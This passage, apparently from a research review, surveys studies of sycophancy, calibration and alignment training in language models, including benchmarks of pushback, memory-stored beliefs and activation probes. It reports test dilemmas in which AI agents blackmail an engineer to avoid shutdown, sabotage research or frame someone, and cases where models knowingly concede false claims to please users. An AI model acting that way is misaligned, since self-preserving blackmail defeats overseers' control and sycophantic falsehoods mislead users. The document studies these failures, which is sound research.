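Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations draw on real conversations with OpenAI's products, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. This comparison is rough because the two groups measure different behaviours. Still, the benefit in ordinary use may be well below the average across all 53.

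### Truthfulness, sycophancy and a missing measure

In the trait conversations, the average truthfulness score rose from 0.371 to 0.542, and metacognitive transparency from 0.323 to 0.467. These gains are large, but both scores are based on the same kind of rubric that supplied the training reward, so they show that the model learned to meet the graders' criteria.

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured sycophancy with the test by Perez and colleagues in which users reveal their opinions in short biographies. They include the result in a chart of the gains but give no figure in the text. Many of the test's questions are matters of opinion, so a model with a better score follows the user's stance less but doesn't necessarily follow the evidence more.

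None of the tests they describe compares stated probabilities with outcomes. MASK, one of the honesty benchmarks on which the model improved, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, so a model can pass if it sincerely believes something false. AbstentionBench, which they used to compare OpenAI's released models, tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. This is closer to measuring calibration, but a refusal shows only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold.

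The trait-trained model also became more accurate, which makes its calibration harder to guess. It answered 76.2% of GPQA's science questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for the baseline. If both models had stated 80% confidence in every answer, the higher accuracy alone would have cut the calibration error from 8.5 points to 3.8.

Two replies in the paper show what a rubric can miss. A user who got itchy, watery eyes every spring demanded a definite diagnosis. The baseline called it classic hay fever. The trait-trained model said the symptoms most strongly fit seasonal allergies and an infection was much less likely, but it could not diagnose the user for certain online. Suppose readers take the blunt reply as 99% confidence and the hedged one as 85%. The avoidable part of the expected Brier score is (p − q)², where p is the confidence readers infer and q is the share of such users who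 have hay fever.

| Share who have hay fever | Blunt reply (99%) | Hedged reply (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0361 | 0.0025 |
| 97% | 0.0004 | 0.0144 |

If 80% of people with these symptoms have hay fever, the hedged reply is much better calibrated, but if 97% do, the blunt one is. A grader who rewards visible uncertainty would prefer the hedged reply in both cases. To reward calibration, the grader would need to know the rough percentage.

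### Harmful instructions and harmful training

A trained disposition should also persist when prompts encourage the opposite behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues placed instructions before each conversation telling the model to adopt a persona. The bad medical persona directly opposed calibration by giving misleading guidance, including overconfident claims where the facts were uncertain. Another persona elicited replies about mental health that OpenAI's rules forbid. A helpful persona encouraged careful advice that acknowledged uncertainty. The table gives average scores on five tests of health and mental health.

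| Instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The helpful persona raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. A model can resist bad influences merely because it resists influence of any kind, as seemed to be the case with Claude Opus 5. But an instruction to play a bad doctor is a crude form of pressure, and the experiment does not show how the model would respond to a friendly user who keeps insisting on a mistaken diagnosis.

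The team's other test of persistence was later training on bad medical advice. The table gives the change in each score after this training and shows where the trait-trained model held up best.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
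| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

On the persona account, the harmful training changed the trait-trained model's medical behaviour without fully replacing its character. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general. Elsewhere in the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues compare the trait-trained model with one trained on the standard mix. Giving the standard-mix model the same harmful training would show how much protection comes from the traits themselves.

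### Examples of good conduct, with and without reasons

While OpenAI's experiment changed the reward, Anthropic worked mostly on the examples and documents that a model learns from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goals by acting unethically. In one, the agent reads company emails, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds evidence of the engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

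The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse.

They then changed the examples without changing the decisions in them. While generating the replies, they added instructions to the prompt, such as a request to reason carefully about the role of AI agents and acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action. They removed these instructions before training, so the model trained only on the replies. The new replies were more likely to discuss the ethical considerations openly, whereas the earlier ones often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on replies generated with the best set of instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

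The most efficient training material was conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as a set of examples that was 28 times larger and closely resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with about 1% when they included it. Two datasets with the same prompts and general purpose can therefore produce very different models, and a developer who tried only the weaker one might conclude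 that honesty training does not carry over.

Examples without reasons may carry over poorly because a model could draw many different lessons from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on different documents explaining an assistant's preferences. One set explained them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American ones. They then trained both copies on the same examples of an assistant preferring certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

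Training in calibrated language has the same ambiguity. Suppose the training examples show an assistant writing "I'm not certain, but" before doubtful claims. A model could reproduce these examples by learning to match its confidence to the evidence, to sound modest, or to hedge whenever the subject is medical. Researchers would need to test it on unfamiliar questions to find out which rule it had learned.

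Li and colleagues call their method midtraining because it comes between training on general text and training on examples of behaviour. They also applied it to dilemmas like those in the Claude experiments, using documents about why an AI should not cling to its own existence. The figures below are rates of misbehaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 68% | 54% |
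| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may shrink with more data. On Qwen3-32B, a much larger set of examples with written reasoning eventually matched documents and examples together, with both close to zero.

They also compared documents that stated five bare rules with documents that explained the values behind them. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify causing harm. Explaining the values reduced the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed subrules reduced it to 12%. A model might similarly misuse a rule such as "state your uncertainty", for instance by citing uncertainty to avoid telling a user something unwelcome, but these experiments did not test this.

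### The same weights in a different context

The Claude experiments also produced evidence for the persona account's less comforting prediction. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though its behaviour was far from perfect under its own name too. Their explanation is that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to what its original training text suggests an AI would do in one. On this account, safety training had shaped the Claude character, and a different name weakened the model's connection to it.

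They then gave a model synthetic stories about AI systems that behave well, to change what it expects of AI characters in general. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. But Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character.

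Training can also carry over poorly when the context changes less dramatically. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, which did not prepare them well for work as agents with tools. In a later experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing chat exercises. Behaviour in the agent dilemmas then improved faster during training, even though the tools were of no use for the exercises. Researchers have tested Brier rewards only with fixed prompts. If the same pattern holds for these rewards, the gains in calibration should weaken when a user asks for a business plan instead of an answer with a percentage.

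Researchers disagree about how long the effects of training on documents last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, documents about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference.

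The later training could explain part of this conflict. Anthropic's team used exercises aimed at preventing harm, which reward the same behaviour that the documents encourage. The other team's reasoning training mostly rewards solving problems, so it doesn't reinforce what the documents taught. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's explained the principles in its constitution at length. Each team could test whether this difference matters by training a model on the other's documents, but neither has done so.

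Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement about the company's experience rather than a single experiment, but Lindsey investigates failures in the models that Anthropic releases and was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* describes methods that worked after many attempts and includes several versions that barely worked.

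Training has reduced sycophancy in at least one recent project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods reduced the faults they targeted, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the sycophancy result comes from benchmarks, and a model can do well on many sycophancy benchmarks simply by refusing to change its answers.

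A trained trait that carries over to new situations can bring unwanted traits with it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can lower their accuracy and make them more sycophantic. The persona account would explain this if warm characters in ordinary text tend to avoid unwelcome truths, though a simpler explanation is that examples of warm replies contain fewer corrections. Under either explanation, a company that trains its assistant to be friendlier could make it less honest, even if it never rewards a false statement.

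Comparisons between released models also suggest that different kinds of good behaviour are only loosely related. Jagadeesh and colleagues ranked 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Tests of closely related behaviour, such as two tests of sycophancy, were more strongly correlated.

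A user's insistence is also part of the context. If a prompt that uses another name can weaken a trained character, a long argument with a confident user might do the same. Each turn could make a deferential character more likely, even if the model's first answer was honest and well judged.

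## Tests of pushback within one conversation

A user's objection puts pressure on a model, but it can also be evidence that its answer is wrong, because people tend to object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. To judge whether a model gives in too easily, we first need to know how much an objection should sway it.

### How far an objection should move a model

Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Of 100 such answers, 80 are right and draw 24 objections, while 20 are wrong and draw 12. So 24 of the 36 answers that users object to are right. By Bayes' rule, the model should respond to an objection by lowering its confidence to about 67% and keeping its answer.

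If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection would carry no information, and the model's confidence should stay at 80%. If they objected to 60% of wrong answers but only 6% of right ones, its confidence should fall to 29% after an objection, and it should usually change its answer. So giving in and ignoring the user can both be errors.

The model's starting confidence also matters. With the first set of users, a model that was 60% confident in its answer should drop to 43%, and on a yes-or-no question it should then switch answers. Switching is the right policy even though the first answer will sometimes have been correct, so a test that counts every abandoned correct answer as sycophancy will penalise some good judgement.

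A second objection from an independent person would halve the odds again. If the same user repeats the objection, the odds should fall much less, because someone who objected once will probably do so again whether or not the model is right. A calibrated model should lower its confidence after the first objection, then barely change it until the user offers something new.

### Counting changed answers

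Most tests of pushback record only whether the answer changes. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, a model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives rebuttals. These come in four strengths, from a flat contradiction to one that adds a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the protocol, has a language model write each rebuttal. If the first answer was right, the rebuttal argues for an invented wrong one. If the first answer was wrong, the rebuttal argues for the right one, again with fabricated support.

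SycEval counts a changed answer as sycophancy whether it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Its overall rate was about 58%, and according to *PARROT* (2025), most of that came from wrong answers that became right. Some of those changes may have been reasonable responses to what looked like good evidence.

The choice of grader also affects the score. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the protocol on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. At the strongest rebuttal, GPT-4o flagged 23.2% of the exchanges, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 10.0% of the same exchanges. The researchers then read the 20 of Gemini's 40 flagged exchanges that their own grader had cleared. The model had properly corrected a mistake in nine of them and kept its answer in the other eleven, where Gemini had misread a change of wording or format.

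In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) used SYCON-Bench, a benchmark of five-turn conversations, to test 17 models on assigned debating positions, questions that assume a stereotype and questions that rest on a false premise. They recorded the turn at which each model first gave in and, in debates, how often it changed sides. On false premises, GPT-4o scored 2.92 out of 5 and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the group, scored 3.21. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

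The benchmark's comparison of base and post-trained models is still relevant because Hong and colleagues conclude from it that alignment training amplifies sycophancy. The table shows how often the model still held its assigned side after one objection, counting only debates in which it took that side in its first reply.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 45% |
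| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama, 70B | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 100% |

The effect is large in two small models and absent or reversed in the largest ones. Even the large differences may overstate the effect, because a base model can seem to resist pressure by repeating itself. When other researchers later put a base version of OLMo 3 under similar pressure, it often settled into a fixed reply, which their test scored as resistance. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained Qwen models held out slightly longer against false premises, and the post-trained Llama models gave in sooner.

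Counting flips can also misclassify a whole conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON-Bench's method to 55 conversations in which new evidence came up partway through. The method recorded a flip in 25 of them, but their grader found nothing wrong with 14 of those. In nine others, the model accommodated the user throughout without changing sides, so the method recorded no fault.

### Sustained pressure on current models

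*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model plays a user who is sure of a false belief, never concedes, and answers each reply from the tested model with a new argument. The tested model has collapsed if it asserts the false belief in its own voice as a general truth, but not if it only gives advice that takes the belief for granted. The table shows the share of 100 questions of each kind on which a model had collapsed.

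| Model | False premise, 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include between 2% and 8% of questions on which the model never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so the judging could have favoured it. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 turns.

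Nearly all these collapses are errors by the Bayesian standard, because the simulated user would object however good the answer was. Its persistence is therefore no evidence that the answer was wrong, and nearly all the tactics it could choose from were fallacies. But we can't infer much from the test about how often models give way in ordinary use, since few people argue for 25 turns. How the user argues also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of false premises within five turns when the user followed SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts, and on 50% when the simulated user adapted to its replies.

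The model weakened its position after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20–26% for other tactics. The simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening, so the difference does not prove that these appeals work better.

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false premises. Tang and colleagues say this is because developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to maintain a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, resistance to pressure is more a set of separate habits than a general disposition. The difference could also arise because the models were less sure of the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

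Pulipaka and colleagues used milder pressure on newer models. In their FIGS benchmark, a simulated user sends five messages about everyday matters, such as a complaint against a colleague. A grader decides whether the model's judgements, praise and recommendations followed the evidence. Failure rates on the 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common fault was yielding to pressure without new evidence, and 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply. The researchers made the scenarios deliberately hard by writing two versions of each and keeping the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, if it failed only one.

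No model failed the FIGS rule that a model should revise its position when given good evidence. This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice experiment, where Claude Opus 5 revised its answers too little in response to reliable sources, though FIGS tested a different Claude model, Fable 5.1. The FIGS rule is also easier to pass, because even a model that merely defers to the user will revise its position when the new evidence supports the user.

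A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first cut Gemini's sycophancy failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. The weights were the same, so this suggests that training has given these models the ability to hold firm but not a strong tendency to do so unprompted. The prompt also made them colder. In 110 separate scenarios about acknowledging a user's feelings and choices, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, cut Gemini's sycophancy failure rate to 24.9% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

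### Measuring the change in confidence

A model can lose confidence without changing its answer. In an informal test for TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), GPT-6 kept answering through three objections that Canberra is the capital of Australia. When asked to judge an invented quarrel between two friends, it blamed the same friend throughout, but softened its firm verdict to "only slightly" after two objections that added no facts about the quarrel. SycEval and SYCON-Bench would record no change in the second case. SPINE scores firmness from 0 to 4 and FIGS scores the severity of a failure from 1 to 4, but neither scale is a probability.

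In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared changes in a model's confidence with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from adjusted token probabilities. They then told it another language model's answer and how accurate that model was. In some trials, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

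When a question has two possible answers and an adviser disagrees with the model, a model that follows Bayes' rule switches only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. It should ignore an adviser who is right half the time, because that is no better than chance. The last column shows how Gemma behaved when it could not see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Switched more than half the time below |
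|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

In these trials, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. When Gemma could see its first answer, it made the opposite error. Its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points even without advice, and it switched answers after opposing advice 39% of the time, down from 85%. The two errors partly cancelled, so final confidence was about 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. The earlier answer is also visible in an ordinary chat, so a model's confidence there could be nearly right only because two large errors offset each other. GPT-4o showed both biases too, but the experiment predates the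 current models, and the advice was presented as coming from another model rather than the user.

In a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models adopted a wrong answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. When the user and a reliable source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Current models give more weight to more reliable sources, but an unsupported claim from a user still sways them too much, and more than the same claim from a neutral third party.

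An opinion can also be evidence on questions with no answer key, such as moral ones. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for such cases. The first compares the probability a model states when the user holds an opinion with the probability it states when an unnamed third party holds the same opinion. Any extra shift towards the opinion when it is the user's counts as sycophancy. For the second, the model states its initial probability and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence.

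Atwell and colleagues found that several models shifted towards the user's view. These shifts usually made models that already overreacted to evidence less consistent with Bayes' rule, but sometimes brought models that underreacted closer to it. Two forms of fine-tuning that rewarded consistency reduced both the sycophantic shifts and the departures from Bayes' rule. This training needs no answer key, so it is attractive for advice and other open questions. However, a model can be consistent without being calibrated. For example, a model that wrongly assumes users object to right and wrong answers equally often would be perfectly consistent if it never changed its confidence after an objection.

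### Whether people would call it sycophancy

Kumaran and colleagues worked from token probabilities. The other studies rely on language models or fixed rules to judge the outcomes, and in several a model also plays the user. Batzner and colleagues criticized this practice more generally in 2025. They identified five ways of measuring sycophancy: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false statement, and having another model grade the responses. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Only one used human evaluators, who were asked about overall performance.

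The criticism matters less for factual questions than for disputes over tone. On a factual question, the evidence determines whether an objection justified a change of confidence, and a user who doesn't know the answer may see nothing wrong when a model gives in to the objection. In disputes over tone, researchers who count any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as sycophancy may penalise replies that most people would find both honest and kind.

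Newer benchmarks check their automated judges against human labels, which answers part of the criticism. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the FIGS judge agreed with the human labels on sycophancy at 0.75 in one set of conversations and 0.63 in another. The human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.60. However, the annotators applied the researchers' definitions to simulated conversations, and nobody asked people in a real disagreement with a model whether its reply seemed insincere.

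### A changed estimate or mere compliance

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, its estimate may have changed too, or it may be writing what the user wants while its estimate stays the same. In the first case, the model needs to learn how much weight an objection deserves. In the second, it needs to learn to report the estimate it already has.

Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but at turn 12 it agreed that they weigh cars. In its reasoning, the model called this agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. When models gave in to false premises, the correct fact still appeared in their reasoning in 83% of cases for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 50% for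 Claude Sonnet 5. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that models often concede to please the user.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. A model can mention a fact in its reasoning while giving it a low probability, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Shapira and colleagues' experiment, which hid the answer from the user, is also evidence against a wish to please, but it tested a single assertion, and a model may well respond differently to a long argument.

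Token probabilities provide more direct evidence. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's reasoning supports the correct option under pressure, but the model then gives a different answer. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable of the four options just after the reasoning ended. The answer therefore usually changed at the last step, which looks more like compliance than a revised estimate.

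In other cases the estimate seems to move during the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict how strongly it leans towards a user's wrong suggestion after each sentence. Activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified sycophantic sentences with more than 90% accuracy, while checking whether a sentence mentioned the user did little better than chance. Both processes probably occur, and how often each does may vary by model, as Claude Sonnet 5's 50% suggests.

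### What internal signals can show

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether an answer is true. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it or that it amounts to a belief.

*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The model's judgement may have changed, or the probe may have been tracking whichever answer the model was about to defend. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns of the second possibility, that a probe may detect what the text is about to state rather than what the model will conclude. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that a reading taken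 after a question shows only what the model favours at that point, so a later shift does not prove that the model held an earlier belief and then changed it.

Probes can also help test whether calibration training changes more than a model's wording. *Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which the internal direction that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one behind stated confidence. If this is common, a developer could train a model to state different percentages without changing its internal signal of accuracy, or use that signal to correct the percentages.

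A probe can detect a signal that has little influence on a model's behaviour, so researchers have to alter the signal to find out whether it has an effect. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which adjusting the activations along a probe's direction had limited effect. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) both read and altered signals for agreement. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer, with a user who claimed either the right answer or a wrong one. For each kind of agreement, they found a direction in the space of activations by subtracting the average activations without it from the average with it.

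In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were almost identical (similarity 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). Adding the false-agreement direction to the model's activations changed its rate of agreement with false claims by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest effect on true agreement or praise averaged about 1 point. On SYCON-Bench, the same kind of intervention made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the true-agreement direction.

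A model that writes "yes, you're right" can be in quite different internal states depending on whether the claim is true. Since the models knew the answers, the simplest explanation is that their activations still represent a false claim as false while the text endorses it. That would suggest that the models are complying rather than changing their estimates. But the unaltered model almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, so the researchers had probably written the sycophantic replies for it. A model under real pressure might be in a different state. There was also almost no false agreement to reduce, so the main experiment increased it instead.

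Vennemeyer and colleagues infer that developers can suppress false agreement without harming true agreement. Shapira and colleagues found a drawback when they tried something similar in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They identified 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported giving way to users, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and general abilities hardly changed. But the models became less likely to correct their mistakes when a reliable source pointed to the right answer. When the researchers searched instead for weights that supported learning from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000.

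The two findings are compatible. Vennemeyer and colleagues define true agreement as endorsing a correct claim that already matches the model's own answer, so the model has nothing to revise. Shapira and colleagues tested whether a model would abandon a wrong answer. Suppressing deference could leave a model able to endorse correct claims but less able to revise its answers, and it needs to be able to revise them to lower its confidence from 80% to 67% when a user's objection carries some information.

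## Tests with stored memory across conversations

A user's objections normally disappear when a session ends. But a product with stored memory may save a user's mistaken opinion and show it to the model weeks later, when the user asks a neutral question.

### How a belief reaches the next session

Memory systems differ in detail, but most work in roughly the same way:

1. A language model reads a session and extracts short statements from it, such as "User is vegetarian". According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, ChatGPT can do this at every turn, while Claude does it when the session ends.
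2. The system stores the statements outside the model. Some systems also add dates, merge duplicates or link related statements.
3. In a later session, the system retrieves statements that seem related to the user's request. Many products skip this step and load everything they have saved.
4. The system places the statements in the new context, often as a bulleted list ahead of the user's question.

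The model then answers from the notes, without seeing the conversation they came from. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the notes omit a correction. A user claims that vegetarians and meat-eaters smoke about equally, so studies of their health can ignore smoking. The assistant replies that smoking often differs between the two groups and that researchers should account for it, but the user maintains the claim. Mem0, a widely used memory system, saves only a note that the user believes smoking habits are similar across dietary groups, and nothing about the correction. A model is then asked a multiple-choice question about which lifestyle factors distort such studies. It answers correctly without the note, but with the note it chooses the option that fits the user's belief.

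The note accurately records the user's belief. Saving the correction as well does not always help. On the same question, another system retrieved six statements, including that smoking habits can vary significantly between dietary groups and that the assistant had advised allowing for this, but the model still switched to the wrong answer.

### Testing three memory systems

Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST from 398 science and medical questions and 200 everyday moral dilemmas. For each, a language model invented a plausible mistaken belief, and two models acted out a short conversation in which a user held that belief. In the standard version, the assistant politely corrects the user, and the user persists. The tested model later gets the original question, which doesn't mention the user's view.

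The researchers gave the model either the whole earlier conversation or the notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had made from it. Among the questions the model had answered correctly without any context, they counted how often it switched to the option the user's belief suggested. The table shows the results for the moral dilemmas.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
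| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase over the whole conversation as up to 40%. This can't be a relative increase, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose 25-fold with Mem0. It makes more sense as percentage points, though Kimi K2.5's rate rose by 53.6 points, which is also above 40.

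The effects were much smaller on science and medicine questions. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 5.7% with the whole conversation and from 4.3% to 14.4% with Mem0. MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with MemOS than with the whole conversation. On a separate set of mathematics questions, GPT-5.2 almost never switched under any condition. Bensal and colleagues suggest that memory influences models most when questions are ambiguous and the model is less confident.

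The moral results are also harder to interpret. In one dilemma, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the benchmark counts standing up to the bully as correct and running away as wrong, though many sensible people would run. The question is also about what "the user" should do, so a model might reasonably use a note about the user's values to judge what would suit them. The science results are therefore better evidence that stored beliefs can override facts, and they show a modest effect.

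Memory also helped when the user had been right. When a model had first answered wrongly, notes of the user's correct belief moved it to the right answer 72–87% of the time on the moral dilemmas and 38–43% on science. A model that ignored its notes would lose this benefit. How much weight a model should give a note depends on how often users are right. MIST can't be used to determine that weight because its users were always wrong in one version and always right in another.

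### Why a short note can outweigh the whole conversation

Part of the difference arises because memory systems can lose the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, models switched answers on 43.7% of the moral dilemmas when the assistant had agreed with the user and on 42.1% when it had firmly disagreed, so the assistant's objections made almost no difference. With Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant said, disagreement cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user had admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

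But when the assistant had agreed with the user throughout, leaving no correction to lose, the rate with the whole conversation was still only 15.5%. How a system presents the notes also seems to matter. When Bensal and colleagues put the full conversation into the prompt they used for memories, models switched on 21.4% of the moral dilemmas, compared with 12.6% in a minimal prompt. Models may take a list of "available memories" as a cue to use them.

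A similar pattern appears with real users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 American students who used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A language model classed a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and this judgement matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

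Some replies had no context, some had a student's full chat history as context, and some had a profile that a model had distilled from that history. The last two columns show changes in percentage points, estimated by regression.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
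| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

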